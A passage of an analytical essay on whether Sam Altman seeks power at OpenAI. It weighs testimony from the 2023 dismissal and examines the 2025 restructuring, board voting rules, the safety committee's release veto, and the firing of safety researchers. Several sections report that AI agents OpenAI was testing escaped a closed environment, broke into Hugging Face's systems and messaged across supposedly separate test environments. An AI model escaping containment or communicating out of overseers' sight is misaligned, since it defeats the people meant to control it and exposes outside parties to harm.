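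The 97% estimate would be right only if the episodes were independent, apart from their shared link to a wish for power. They plainly are not. An executive who avoids unpleasant conversations will avoid many of them, and one who thinks of the board as a formality will forget to tell it about one launch after another. After the first episode, a second is therefore less surprising on any explanation. If the first has a ratio of 3 and each of the other three only 1.2, the estimate is 69%. Both sets of numbers are assumptions, but the gap between 69% and 97% comes entirely from treating one habit as four independent pieces of evidence.

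Counting accusers can mislead in the same way, because one complaint by Murati could have reached the jury from her, from Sutskever and from a former director, and sounded like three. By Sutskever's account, most or all of his screenshots came from Murati, and he did not check several of her claims. He also named her as his source for the allegation that Altman had set her and Daniela Amodei against each other. He said in court that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time," according to The Star. *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Toner, in video testimony the week before, described Sutskever's decision to confide his concerns as a starting point for the dismissal.

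Some of the evidence came from people other than Murati. Toner and Zilis knew as directors that nobody had told the board about ChatGPT, and Amodei's notes describe his own dealings with Altman years earlier. There are therefore perhaps three separate lines of evidence, far fewer than the number of witnesses. Together they suggest that Altman was not candid, but they show much less about why.

### What the witnesses stood to gain

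Most of Altman's accusers have either become his competitors or lost their positions in the dispute with him. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, an AI company. Murati also left and co-founded an AI start-up, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Amodei runs Anthropic. In May 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's company were all planning to sell shares to the public, so doubts about Altman's honesty could benefit his rivals financially. Toner and McCauley have no competing company, but they lost their board seats and have reason to defend a decision that turned out badly for them.

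Sutskever wrote his memo in 2023, when he and Murati were still at OpenAI, and Amodei took his notes before Anthropic existed. Commercial rivalry therefore cannot explain what they wrote then, although it may have influenced what they emphasized and remembered in 2025 and 2026. Rivalry inside OpenAI could have influenced Sutskever's memo, since he accused Altman of undermining him and so was a party to one of the quarrels he reported.

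Sutskever and Murati also had some interests that favored Altman. Sutskever stood by his memo even though his stake in OpenAI had gained about $2 billion in value in the six months before the trial and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Murati wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023, so she probably did not invent her complaints to get rid of him. Altman's denials warrant at least as much caution as the accusations, because Musk was asking the court to remove Altman from his job.

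Doubts about witnesses reduce the likelihood ratio, because outsiders usually have only a report of the act. The earlier assumption was that 60% of leaders with a power motive and 20% of those without one would withhold information. If witnesses would report withholding 90% of the time when it happened, and 30% of the time when it did not, through misunderstanding or a grudge, the probability of hearing such a report is 66% for a leader with the motive and 42% for one without. The ratio drops from 3 to about 1.6, and the estimated probability of a power motive is 40% instead of 56%.

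This discount is appropriate where the facts depend on one person's word, as with the conversation about GPT-4 Turbo's safety review. It is hardly needed for the launch of ChatGPT, because directors on opposite sides of later disputes gave matching accounts. Almost all the uncertainty about the launch concerns the reason for the silence.

### Skill at keeping power and the wish for it

Sutskever predicted that the person in charge of AGI will be very good with power. He did not say that such a person would want power for its own sake. But the process that selects for skill with power may also select for the wish to have it, and that possibility affects the starting estimate of 30%.

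By Wasserman's figures, about half of founders lose the top job within three or four years. Those who last longer have presumably been lucky or good at keeping directors, investors and employees on their side. Founders who want power may work harder at this. If 30% of founders want power, and they are twice as likely as others to survive, then 46% of the survivors want power. If survivors who want power are also three times as likely as other survivors to withhold information, then 72% of the survivors who withhold it want power. The 30% and the two ratios are assumptions too, and the result would apply to any founder who had lasted as long as Altman. If the 30% was already an estimate for the heads of leading AI companies, raising it to 46% would count the effect of survival twice.

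Altman's victory is also weaker evidence that he wanted power because leaders are selected for their skill at building alliances. People who want power probably get more practice at this, so the skill is some evidence of the wish. But since the job requires the skill of any leader, one who wanted power could not have been much more likely to win than one who didn't.

Asking leaders what they want does not solve the problem. Wasserman quotes earlier researchers who thought it would be very difficult, if not impossible, to establish entrepreneurs' "true" beliefs from interviews, and he studied their decisions instead. Studying decisions works best when two motives would lead to different choices, and a skilled leader can often avoid facing such a choice. Someone who keeps a board friendly for years never has to decide whether to obey a hostile one. Such a leader can also offer to accept a check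 on their power without giving up much, if they expect to get along with whoever exercises it.

The evidence is harder to interpret because Altman's skill is in doubt. Sutskever thought Altman could make a plot against him disappear, yet the board shrank until four people could remove him, and he did not see the dismissal coming. If Altman was as capable as Sutskever believed, the empty seats suggest that he was not trying very hard to control the board. Or he may have been less capable, and wanted control but failed to count the votes.

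## Whether the restructuring left the chief executive less accountable

If Altman resisted the board because he wanted power, he would probably have used his return to weaken whoever could dismiss him next. OpenAI rebuilt its legal structure in the two years after the crisis, while he remained chief executive. The company first proposed to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that plan under pressure from two state attorneys general. The structure it adopted in October 2025 leaves the nonprofit with most of its old power over the chief executive, but only indirectly.

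### The plan to end nonprofit control

The first restructuring, in 2019, did little to free Altman from oversight. The nonprofit's directors controlled the new capped-profit company, and four of them used that authority to dismiss him in 2023. However Karnofsky voted, he objected to the price the nonprofit was getting, and critics made much the same complaint in 2025.

OpenAI's December 2024 plan went much further. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of OpenAI's critics that includes a former employee and several public-interest lawyers, argues in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit would have kept only the powers of a minority shareholder. The attorneys general would also have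 lost nearly all their oversight of the business, because they supervise charities and the charity would no longer have been running it.

Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) describes the restructuring as Altman's plan for the company to buy its independence from the board that had fired him. Of all the steps since 2019, this one best fits the view that he acted out of ambition.

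Even so, Altman would still have had a boss after the restructuring. Directors elected by shareholders can dismiss a chief executive, and they often do when results are poor, which OpenAI's nonprofit directors had no special reason to care about. He would have gained friendlier overseers, since the investors had taken his side in November 2023. But by December 2024 the nonprofit's board was friendly too. Most of the directors who had voted against him had left long before, and their successors had unanimously declared him the right leader. He had less need to escape this board than the old one, unless he was thinking about who might sit on it in ten years.

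### Capital and the investors' deadlines

Before the deal closed, OpenAI said it was restructuring to raise the capital its mission required. Few investors want to put tens of billions of dollars into a company that caps their returns.

Investors had also set deadlines. Those who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024, at a valuation of $157 billion, could reportedly ask for their money back if the company did not convert within two years. The Japanese group SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but could cut it to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. The recapitalization closed on October 28, 2025, about two months before SoftBank's deadline. Almost any chief executive with that much money at stake would have pushed for a conversion, so the push is very weak evidence of a wish for power.

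The deadlines explain why OpenAI needed ordinary shares, but they explain less well why the nonprofit had to lose control. The investors went ahead in 2025 with a deal that left the nonprofit in charge, so they apparently did not require an end to its control. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI could have known that in December 2024, and the company proposed the simplest structure it could think of. Or perhaps its leaders wanted to be rid of the nonprofit, and the need for capital gave them a respectable reason. The deadlines were also partly OpenAI's own doing, since it had agreed to them.

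A third motive appeared in February 2025, when Musk was trying to take over the company. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board*, reports that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defense against him. These rights would also have answered critics who thought the nonprofit was losing too much. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report that companies commonly use such powers to entrench their founders. If the nonprofit's directors are loyal mainly to the company and its management, the special votes protect that management from Microsoft and other large shareholders. Whether the voting rights constrain Altman or protect him therefore depends on who sits on the nonprofit's board.

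### The reversal

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news of the planned conversion came out. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are all of humanity. Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general for OpenAI's May 2025 announcement that the nonprofit would stay in control.

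Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that OpenAI had made several changes because of its talks with the attorneys general, and that these changes had improved the company. The reversal is therefore poor evidence that Altman was willing to be overseen. It mainly shows that two officials with legal power over the charity could stop a plan he had backed, and that he gave way without taking them to court.

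Outside critics were pressing the same officials. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's purpose was not to build AGI but to ensure that it benefits everyone, and that giving up control would betray that purpose. A separate group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated ten days after the reversal, told Bonta that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus and commitment to its founding principles.

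The May announcement left much unsettled. Not For Private Gain objected that directors of the new corporation would have no primary duty to the mission unless its certificate of incorporation included one. The directors' duty to the mission became one of the main subjects of negotiation over the next five months.

### What California and Delaware obtained

California and Delaware each agreed, on conditions, not to object to the recapitalization, but neither formally approved it. California's conditions are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on October 27. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's consent, and a San Francisco court can enforce it. Delaware's conditions are nearly the same.

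The OpenAI Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N. While it holds these shares, its board alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them. Class N is separate from the Foundation's ordinary shares. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole financial stake and still choose the company's board.

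The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell itself or its main assets, or issue more Class N shares, among other things. It also needs consent to create new stock that carries votes for directors, with an exception for one existing class. Altman could therefore get shares with extra votes only if the Foundation's board agreed, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that he is taking no equity in the new company. Someone designing a structure to escape accountability would very likely have included such shares, though the attorneys general might have refused them.

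The Foundation's board can give up its Class N shares. It can dismiss a chief executive without notifying California, but it must give the state 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission for the company, or an amendment that takes away its right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to study such a proposal at OpenAI's expense.

Other shareholders also have some power over directors. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove a company director, but they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation picks the replacements. At closing, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If each share carries one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would have taken nine-tenths of the remaining shares,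 which would have been impossible without Microsoft. This makes it hard for investors to purge directors who take the mission too seriously, and just as hard to purge directors who are too loyal to Altman.

### How many votes it takes to dismiss Altman

David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk, analyzed the bylaws that OpenAI adopted in October 2025. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), dismissing the chief executive now takes two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, where a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. Schizer calculated that Altman needed only two directors besides himself to keep his job. The newsletter adds that only about a third of large American companies still have supermajority rules, and that most governance organizations think such rules entrench management. The comparison is loose, because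 those rules mostly concern shareholder votes.

The two-thirds rule for dismissing Altman gave him less protection than it seems to. When it took effect, the company's board had seven voting members, Altman and six outsiders. The rule took away Altman's vote on his own dismissal, so removing him required two-thirds of the six outsiders, or four votes. A simple majority of all seven members would also have been four, so the supermajority added nothing. On this count, he needed three allies to block a dismissal. Schizer's figure of two is correct if the bylaw requires more than two-thirds, which would mean five votes out of six.

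The new rule would have made it easier for the November 2023 board to dismiss Altman. He, Brockman and Sutskever were employees, so only D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner would have had a vote. All three wanted Altman out, so they would not have needed Sutskever's vote.

The rule protected Altman more as the board grew. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors from banking and finance, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. If nobody else has joined or left, the company's board now has nine voting members, eight of them outsiders. Six would then need to vote to dismiss Altman, one more than a simple majority.

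Directors could get around this through the Foundation, whose board has eleven members, including two who have no vote at the company. Suppose that four of the company's eight outside directors want to dismiss Altman, which leaves them two votes short. If the two Foundation directors without a company vote agree with them, they have six of the Foundation's eleven votes. If its bylaws still let a simple majority decide, they could then replace the company directors who opposed the dismissal, and the new board could dismiss him.

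Directors still have the legal power to dismiss Altman, and about six determined ones could use it, but not as quickly as before. In 2023, four directors removed him before he suspected anything. Now a divided board would have to replace some of its own members first, which would give the losing side time to call Altman, the staff and the investors.

| | November 2023 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 | Late 2026 |
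|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can dismiss the chief executive** | A majority of the nonprofit's board | The company's own board | Two-thirds of the company's outside directors (four of six, or five on Schizer's count) | The same rule, now six of eight |
| **Who chooses the directors** | The serving directors | Shareholders, with the nonprofit in a minority | The Foundation chooses the company's directors; its own board fills itself | Unchanged |
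| **Who can stop a release** | The nonprofit's board, through its general authority | The company | The company, or the Foundation's safety committee | Unchanged |
| **How far the two boards overlap** | One board ran everything | Not announced | Seven of eight Foundation directors sit on both | Nine of eleven sit on both |
| **What votes Altman holds** | One of six | Not announced | One of eight at the Foundation and one of seven at the company, but none on his own dismissal there | One of eleven and one of nine, with the same exclusion |

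The reasons for which directors may dismiss him have also changed. The old directors owed their duty to the mission in every decision. Directors of the new company must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, but must balance it against shareholders' returns on other questions. The 2023 board dismissed Altman over his candor, and WilmerHale found that product safety was not the reason. If company directors lost trust in him in the same way today, they might have to consider how dismissing him would affect the share price. The Foundation's directors would not have to, at least while acting for the Foundation.

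### The power to halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board and is separate from the internal deployment safety board. Under the California memorandum, it can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can stop a model's release even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. The company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he may attend its board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

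That last provision addresses the former directors' complaint that they were the last to hear about releases. Kolter now has a right, backed by an agreement with a state, to know what the company's board knows. That right would not help if Altman withheld information from both boards.

A September 2024 resolution had already given the committee the power to halt releases. The attorneys general made that power harder to take away, since OpenAI must now notify them before any material change. But OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor the contract, and outsiders do not know what counts as a safety and security decision.

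The committee has used its power. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had formally asked for a delay "two times", that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this encouraging, though Kolter gave few details of when or why. This testimony is some of the better evidence that Altman will tolerate a check on his power. A chief executive who wanted no veto above him would probably have fought at least one of those delays, unless they were all too short to matter.

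To stop a release, the committee still has to choose to step in. Under OpenAI's own safety procedures, a group of staff assesses the risks and Altman, or someone he designates, makes the decision (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Some dangers also arise before there is anything to release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents had been exchanging messages across supposedly separate test environments since May. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about these messages before the break-in. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation.

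The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have any staff. By September 2026 the Foundation had hired people to make grants but had not appointed a chief executive. At the trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety." He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been thinking about the committee. Still, his description is odd, because he chairs both boards and the nonprofit's main remaining power is to overrule the company on safety.

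### The same people on two boards

Critics mainly object that the Foundation is supposed to supervise a company that has mostly the same directors. Taylor and his colleagues must put the mission first when they meet as the Foundation's board, but must also look after investors when they meet as the company's board. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that if these directors become loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove them will mean nothing, because they would be supervising themselves.

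OpenAI says it put the same people on both boards "to avoid fragmented governance" and to advance the mission and commercial success together. This reasoning has some merit, because two separate boards could give a chief executive contradictory instructions, or he could play one off against the other, as Altman's accusers say he did with his executives. The attorneys general accepted the overlap but required a majority of independent directors at the company and yearly training for anyone on both boards. The company's own chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers.

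They also required the appointment, within a year, of a second director who would serve only at the Foundation. On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems follow human intentions, then founded the Alignment Research Center to continue that work. He joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Christiano also advises the US government's AI testing center, where he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and from anything to do with OpenAI.

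Christiano takes the possibility of catastrophe from AI seriously and has been publicly skeptical of the industry's safeguards. A board that wanted only compliant members would not have picked him. But *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' website that grades the company on the deal's first year, notes that he arrived about six weeks before the deadline, during an uproar over the Hugging Face attack. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

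The critics might have pressed the point further. California's memorandum says that a "current" director would come to serve only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI wrote at the time that a second director would "transition" to that role. Read literally, this meant that someone already on both boards would leave the company's board. OpenAI brought in a newcomer instead, so no one on both boards had to give up a seat. The result probably satisfies both states, since Delaware asked only for two directors who were not on the company's board, and the critics themselves count it as compliance.

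Kolter and Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board. This makes them the only two directors whose sole duty is to the mission, but it also means they have no vote when the company's board considers dismissing Altman. They can act to remove him only through the Foundation, where they need the support of at least four directors who sit on both boards.

The critics also doubt that the other directors are independent. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, D'Angelo owns part of Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the California deal. Vélez and Vince run companies that are OpenAI customers. OpenAI counts all its directors except Altman as independent, and Not For Private Gain concedes that they meet a narrow definition because none of them works for OpenAI. The memorandum leaves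 the judgment to the company's board, so the directors decide whether their fellow directors are independent.

None of these ties proves that a director would protect Altman. A customer or supplier of OpenAI wants the company to do well, which could be a reason to remove a chief executive who was harming it, but is also a reason to avoid another upheaval like the one in November 2023. Ellen Aprill, one of the legal scholars who traced OpenAI's original structure, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

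### What the nonprofit gave up and what it received

In 2025 the nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the investors' caps. In return it got 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Its ordinary stake had been small, about 2% according to press reports from 2023, but the old claim would have given it nearly all of the money if AGI proved as lucrative as OpenAI's founders imagined.

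Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have given the nonprofit more than half the company, because it was selling its share of the profits OpenAI would earn if AGI made trillions. OpenAI says that the warrant covers that possibility and that the Foundation is likely to be the largest single beneficiary of OpenAI's success. The board approved the terms unanimously after taking independent financial advice, and California agreed not to object on the condition that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. Outsiders cannot settle the argument because OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant is worth or the details of the old profit caps.

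The Foundation's stake has since grown. Its tax filing, obtained by The New York Times, put the holding at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (BeauHD, 2026) quotes the newspaper's finding that this holding makes the Foundation the country's largest charity by estimated assets. The Foundation had begun 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion.

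Underpaying a nonprofit doesn't in itself make its chief executive harder to dismiss, but the form of payment does affect oversight. In 2023 the directors could say that the company's destruction might be consistent with the mission partly because the charity had so little money at stake in the company. If dismissing Altman now lowered OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose around $17 billion, about 400 times what it gave away in grants in 2025. Its directors could reasonably regard that as money taken from medical research. As Not For Private Gain points out, the warrant adds to this financial pressure because it pays out only if the company grows very fast. The people who have to decide whether to delay a model work for the charity that holds the warrant.

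### Whether directors would dismiss him again

Axios judged in May 2025 that the nonprofit's board could in theory dismiss Altman again, as it had in November 2023, but was very unlikely to do so. That still seems right, though the new legal structure is only a small part of the reason. Staff and investors kept the leverage they used in 2023 after the recapitalization, and any director who considers dismissing Altman knows that the last attempt ended with his reinstatement.

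Other changes made the chief executive more accountable. Altman is now the only executive on either board, whereas three of the six directors used to be executives. The attorneys general meet members of the Foundation's board twice a year and the company's senior managers every quarter, so directors with doubts about him can raise them with officials who have real power. In 2023 the directors had no such ally, or did not think to look for one. Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom." CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that the deal settled an investigation by Bonta, but by July 2026 his office had confirmed to Bracy's coalition that it was conducting one. It has since begun looking into the Hugging Face attack.

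Altman's responsibility for the present arrangement is hard to determine. He backed a plan that would have freed him from the nonprofit's control, then accepted one that did not. The two-thirds rule was introduced under his leadership, but someone who had survived a surprise dismissal by four people might want such a rule whether or not he liked power. Directors might also want it, to avoid another such dismissal. The attorneys general did not make its removal a condition of the restructuring.

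OpenAI has begun the process of going public and may list its shares in 2027 or sooner. It has not said publicly that the Class N shares and the safety committee's contract will carry over unchanged. Removing the Foundation's right to appoint directors would require the Foundation's consent and 21 days' notice to California, so Altman could not do it alone or in secret. He would need votes from the Foundation's directors, all but two of whom also sit on the board of the company that is going public.

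## Whether Altman resists other checks as well

The board that dismissed Altman was small and, in Sutskever's view, inexperienced, and most of its members had stopped trusting him. His trouble with it may have been about those particular people. If he has also resisted checks that didn't involve them, such as critical former employees, regulators or outside testers, it is more likely that he dislikes being overruled in general. If he accepts other checks readily, the dispute looks more like one bad relationship.

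This test is easy to misuse. Much of what OpenAI does is not Altman's doing. Where rival companies behave the same way, the cause is probably something they share, usually money, unless all their leaders want power too. The known episodes are also a skewed sample, because most became public after somebody complained, and few people hear about a warning that a chief executive quietly accepted.

### The departure agreements

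In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth. Such agreements weaken board oversight, because former employees are among the few people who can tell directors what managers have left out.

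Altman answered that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the clause embarrassed him, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Days later Vox published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity. Chief executives sign many documents they barely read, so his signature does not prove he knew how his staff were using the power behind the threat, but he had formally approved that power.

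Other executives ran the exit process. Kwon said the company had noticed the problem about a month before the Vox report, and took the blame for not catching it sooner. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises. Anthropic had also put promises not to criticize the company into some severance agreements, and one of its co-founders said in July 2024 that it was removing them. Companies often buy silence to protect their reputations, but threatening equity people have already earned is much harsher than usual.

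The papers date from before Altman's dismissal, so they cannot be a reaction to it. If he knew about the threat, the papers are fairly strong evidence that he wanted to limit scrutiny, and if he did not, they are evidence of carelessness.

### The computing power promised to safety researchers

OpenAI announced its superalignment team in July 2023, to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led the team. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over the next four years. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI broke up the team, saying it would spread the work across its other research groups.

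Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything near the promised amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Outsiders cannot work out the size of the shortfall, partly because the promise was loose. It could have meant a fifth of those chips every year, or very little at first and much more later. The team lasted only ten months, so OpenAI could say that it still had three years to deliver, but the team was no longer there to use the chips. Altman responded to Leike's criticism by writing that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do."

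OpenAI made the promise, and Altman was responsible for it as chief executive. But a research team without a veto is a check on him only in a loose sense. Chips were scarce, and any given to the team could not serve ChatGPT's paying customers. That explains the shortfall at least as well as a wish for power does. Anthropic and Google faced the same choice, although neither had publicly promised its safety researchers a fixed share. The episode is better evidence of how reliable OpenAI's voluntary commitments are when they become expensive.

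### The final say over releases

In December 2023, weeks after Altman's return, OpenAI first published the procedures that let him decide on releases after advice from staff. The same document let the board reverse his decisions, which makes the timing look less suspicious.

In most companies, the chief executive makes this kind of decision. Anthropic's 2024 policy was slightly stricter and gave the equivalent decision to its chief executive and a designated safety officer together. A company that simply wanted to release products on time would also write a rule like OpenAI's. The rule is therefore very weak evidence about Altman, and how he responds to unwelcome advice is better evidence.

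The record on whether Altman resists other checks is mixed. Murati's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo suggests he was willing to bypass an internal review, but the board's safety committee has delayed releases without meeting resistance. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That allegation concerns executives in general, and a company rushing to keep up with its rivals might ignore such warnings whoever ran it.

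### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the attack independently.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust their work required. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that it did not disclose the specific reasons. The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI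 risks*.

The researchers' accounts differ from the company's and, in their details, from one another. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He wrote, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked trade secrets, which he denies. Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

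In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered the charges in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They wrote that Wang had received access to the inbox for recruiting, that the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked, and that she told the executive within minutes when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. Balesni had been working on an agreement among AI companies to keep their models monitorable, so that people can still check a model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior. He says he did this in discussion with directors and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from what he shared. All three deny leaking a story about a design that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor.

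OpenAI and the researchers it fired could be disagreeing honestly. The researchers say that OpenAI was writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, so Korbak could have followed the rules as he understood them and still broken them in the company's eyes. Wang agrees that she opened an email she should not have seen. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the three had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, which implies that some did involve the evaluator. OpenAI's public denial and Korbak's account could both be accurate if the company objected to how he spoke to METR and not to his raising concerns.

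OpenAI treated the researchers much as the 2023 board had treated Altman. It made a general charge about trust, published no examples, and, they say, gave them no chance to answer a rumor about a board-level memo. The lack of detail does not show that either charge was false, but it makes the researchers' dismissals more frightening to other employees, who cannot tell what would get them dismissed.

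Nothing public shows that Altman made the decision. OpenAI's head of safety told Korbak that the company no longer trusted him. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to keep a promise Altman made about outside evaluators, and they do not accuse him. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

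OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, saying he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had only sent a harmless planning document to outside researchers for comment. He also said the company had earlier given him a formal warning for sharing with board members a memo about its poor security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to the dismissal. If the warning happened as he describes, managers punished an employee for informing the board, though he did not say that Altman ordered it.

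Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its AI ethics team, in 2021 and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. Her supporters saw the firing as punishment for her criticism. All these companies have secrets worth billions of dollars, and the people who work most closely with outsiders are the most likely to share too much. Such disputes would therefore arise even under leaders who welcome criticism.

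### Regulation in general and particular bills

In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a new agency to license the most capable AI models. TIME reported the next month that OpenAI had privately lobbied the European Union to keep general-purpose systems like its own from automatically counting as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous."

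In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue those that did not. Kwon wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that the federal government should set such rules. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill even though it would have covered his company.

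OpenAI may have sincerely wanted one national law rather than fifty state laws, but Congress was not close to passing one, so in practice the company was arguing for no binding rules for some time. Altman himself changed position on licensing, which is the best evidence here that he likes checks less as they become more likely. Commercial interest also explains the change, since a license might have protected OpenAI when it was far ahead in 2023, but by 2025 would have slowed it down while Chinese competitors were catching up.

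OpenAI's treatment of nonprofits that criticized it is harder to explain by commercial motives. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees. Encode had been campaigning for SB 53, which was milder than its predecessor, SB 1047, and became law that September. OpenAI subpoenaed at least six other nonprofits critical of it, according to NBC News.

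Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was secretly funding its critics. That was a fair question to ask in the lawsuit, and Calvin said the answer was no. But Kwon's reply does not explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill unrelated to Musk. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great." The subpoenas came from OpenAI's lawyers, and there is no public evidence that Altman chose the targets. Comparing OpenAI with its rivals isn't useful here, since none of them was defending itself against a similar lawsuit.

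Brockman has gone further in politics than Altman. He used his own money, not OpenAI's, to help fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that backs candidates who favor light regulation. The group worked to defeat Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's main AI safety law. Meta has funded similar groups, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favors stronger regulation.

### Voluntary commitments

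OpenAI has accepted several checks that nobody could have forced on it. On September 29, 2026, it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The one-page accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, commitments that *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Basu summarizes it as telling the companies to police themselves. OpenAI's signature is almost no evidence about Altman, because five other companies signed the same page in front of the president.

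Altman made a much more demanding promise. On September 12, 2026, after Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators permanent employee-level access, he said OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". An outsider with such access could learn things that OpenAI's managers had not chosen to report, the kind of information the former directors say they lacked.

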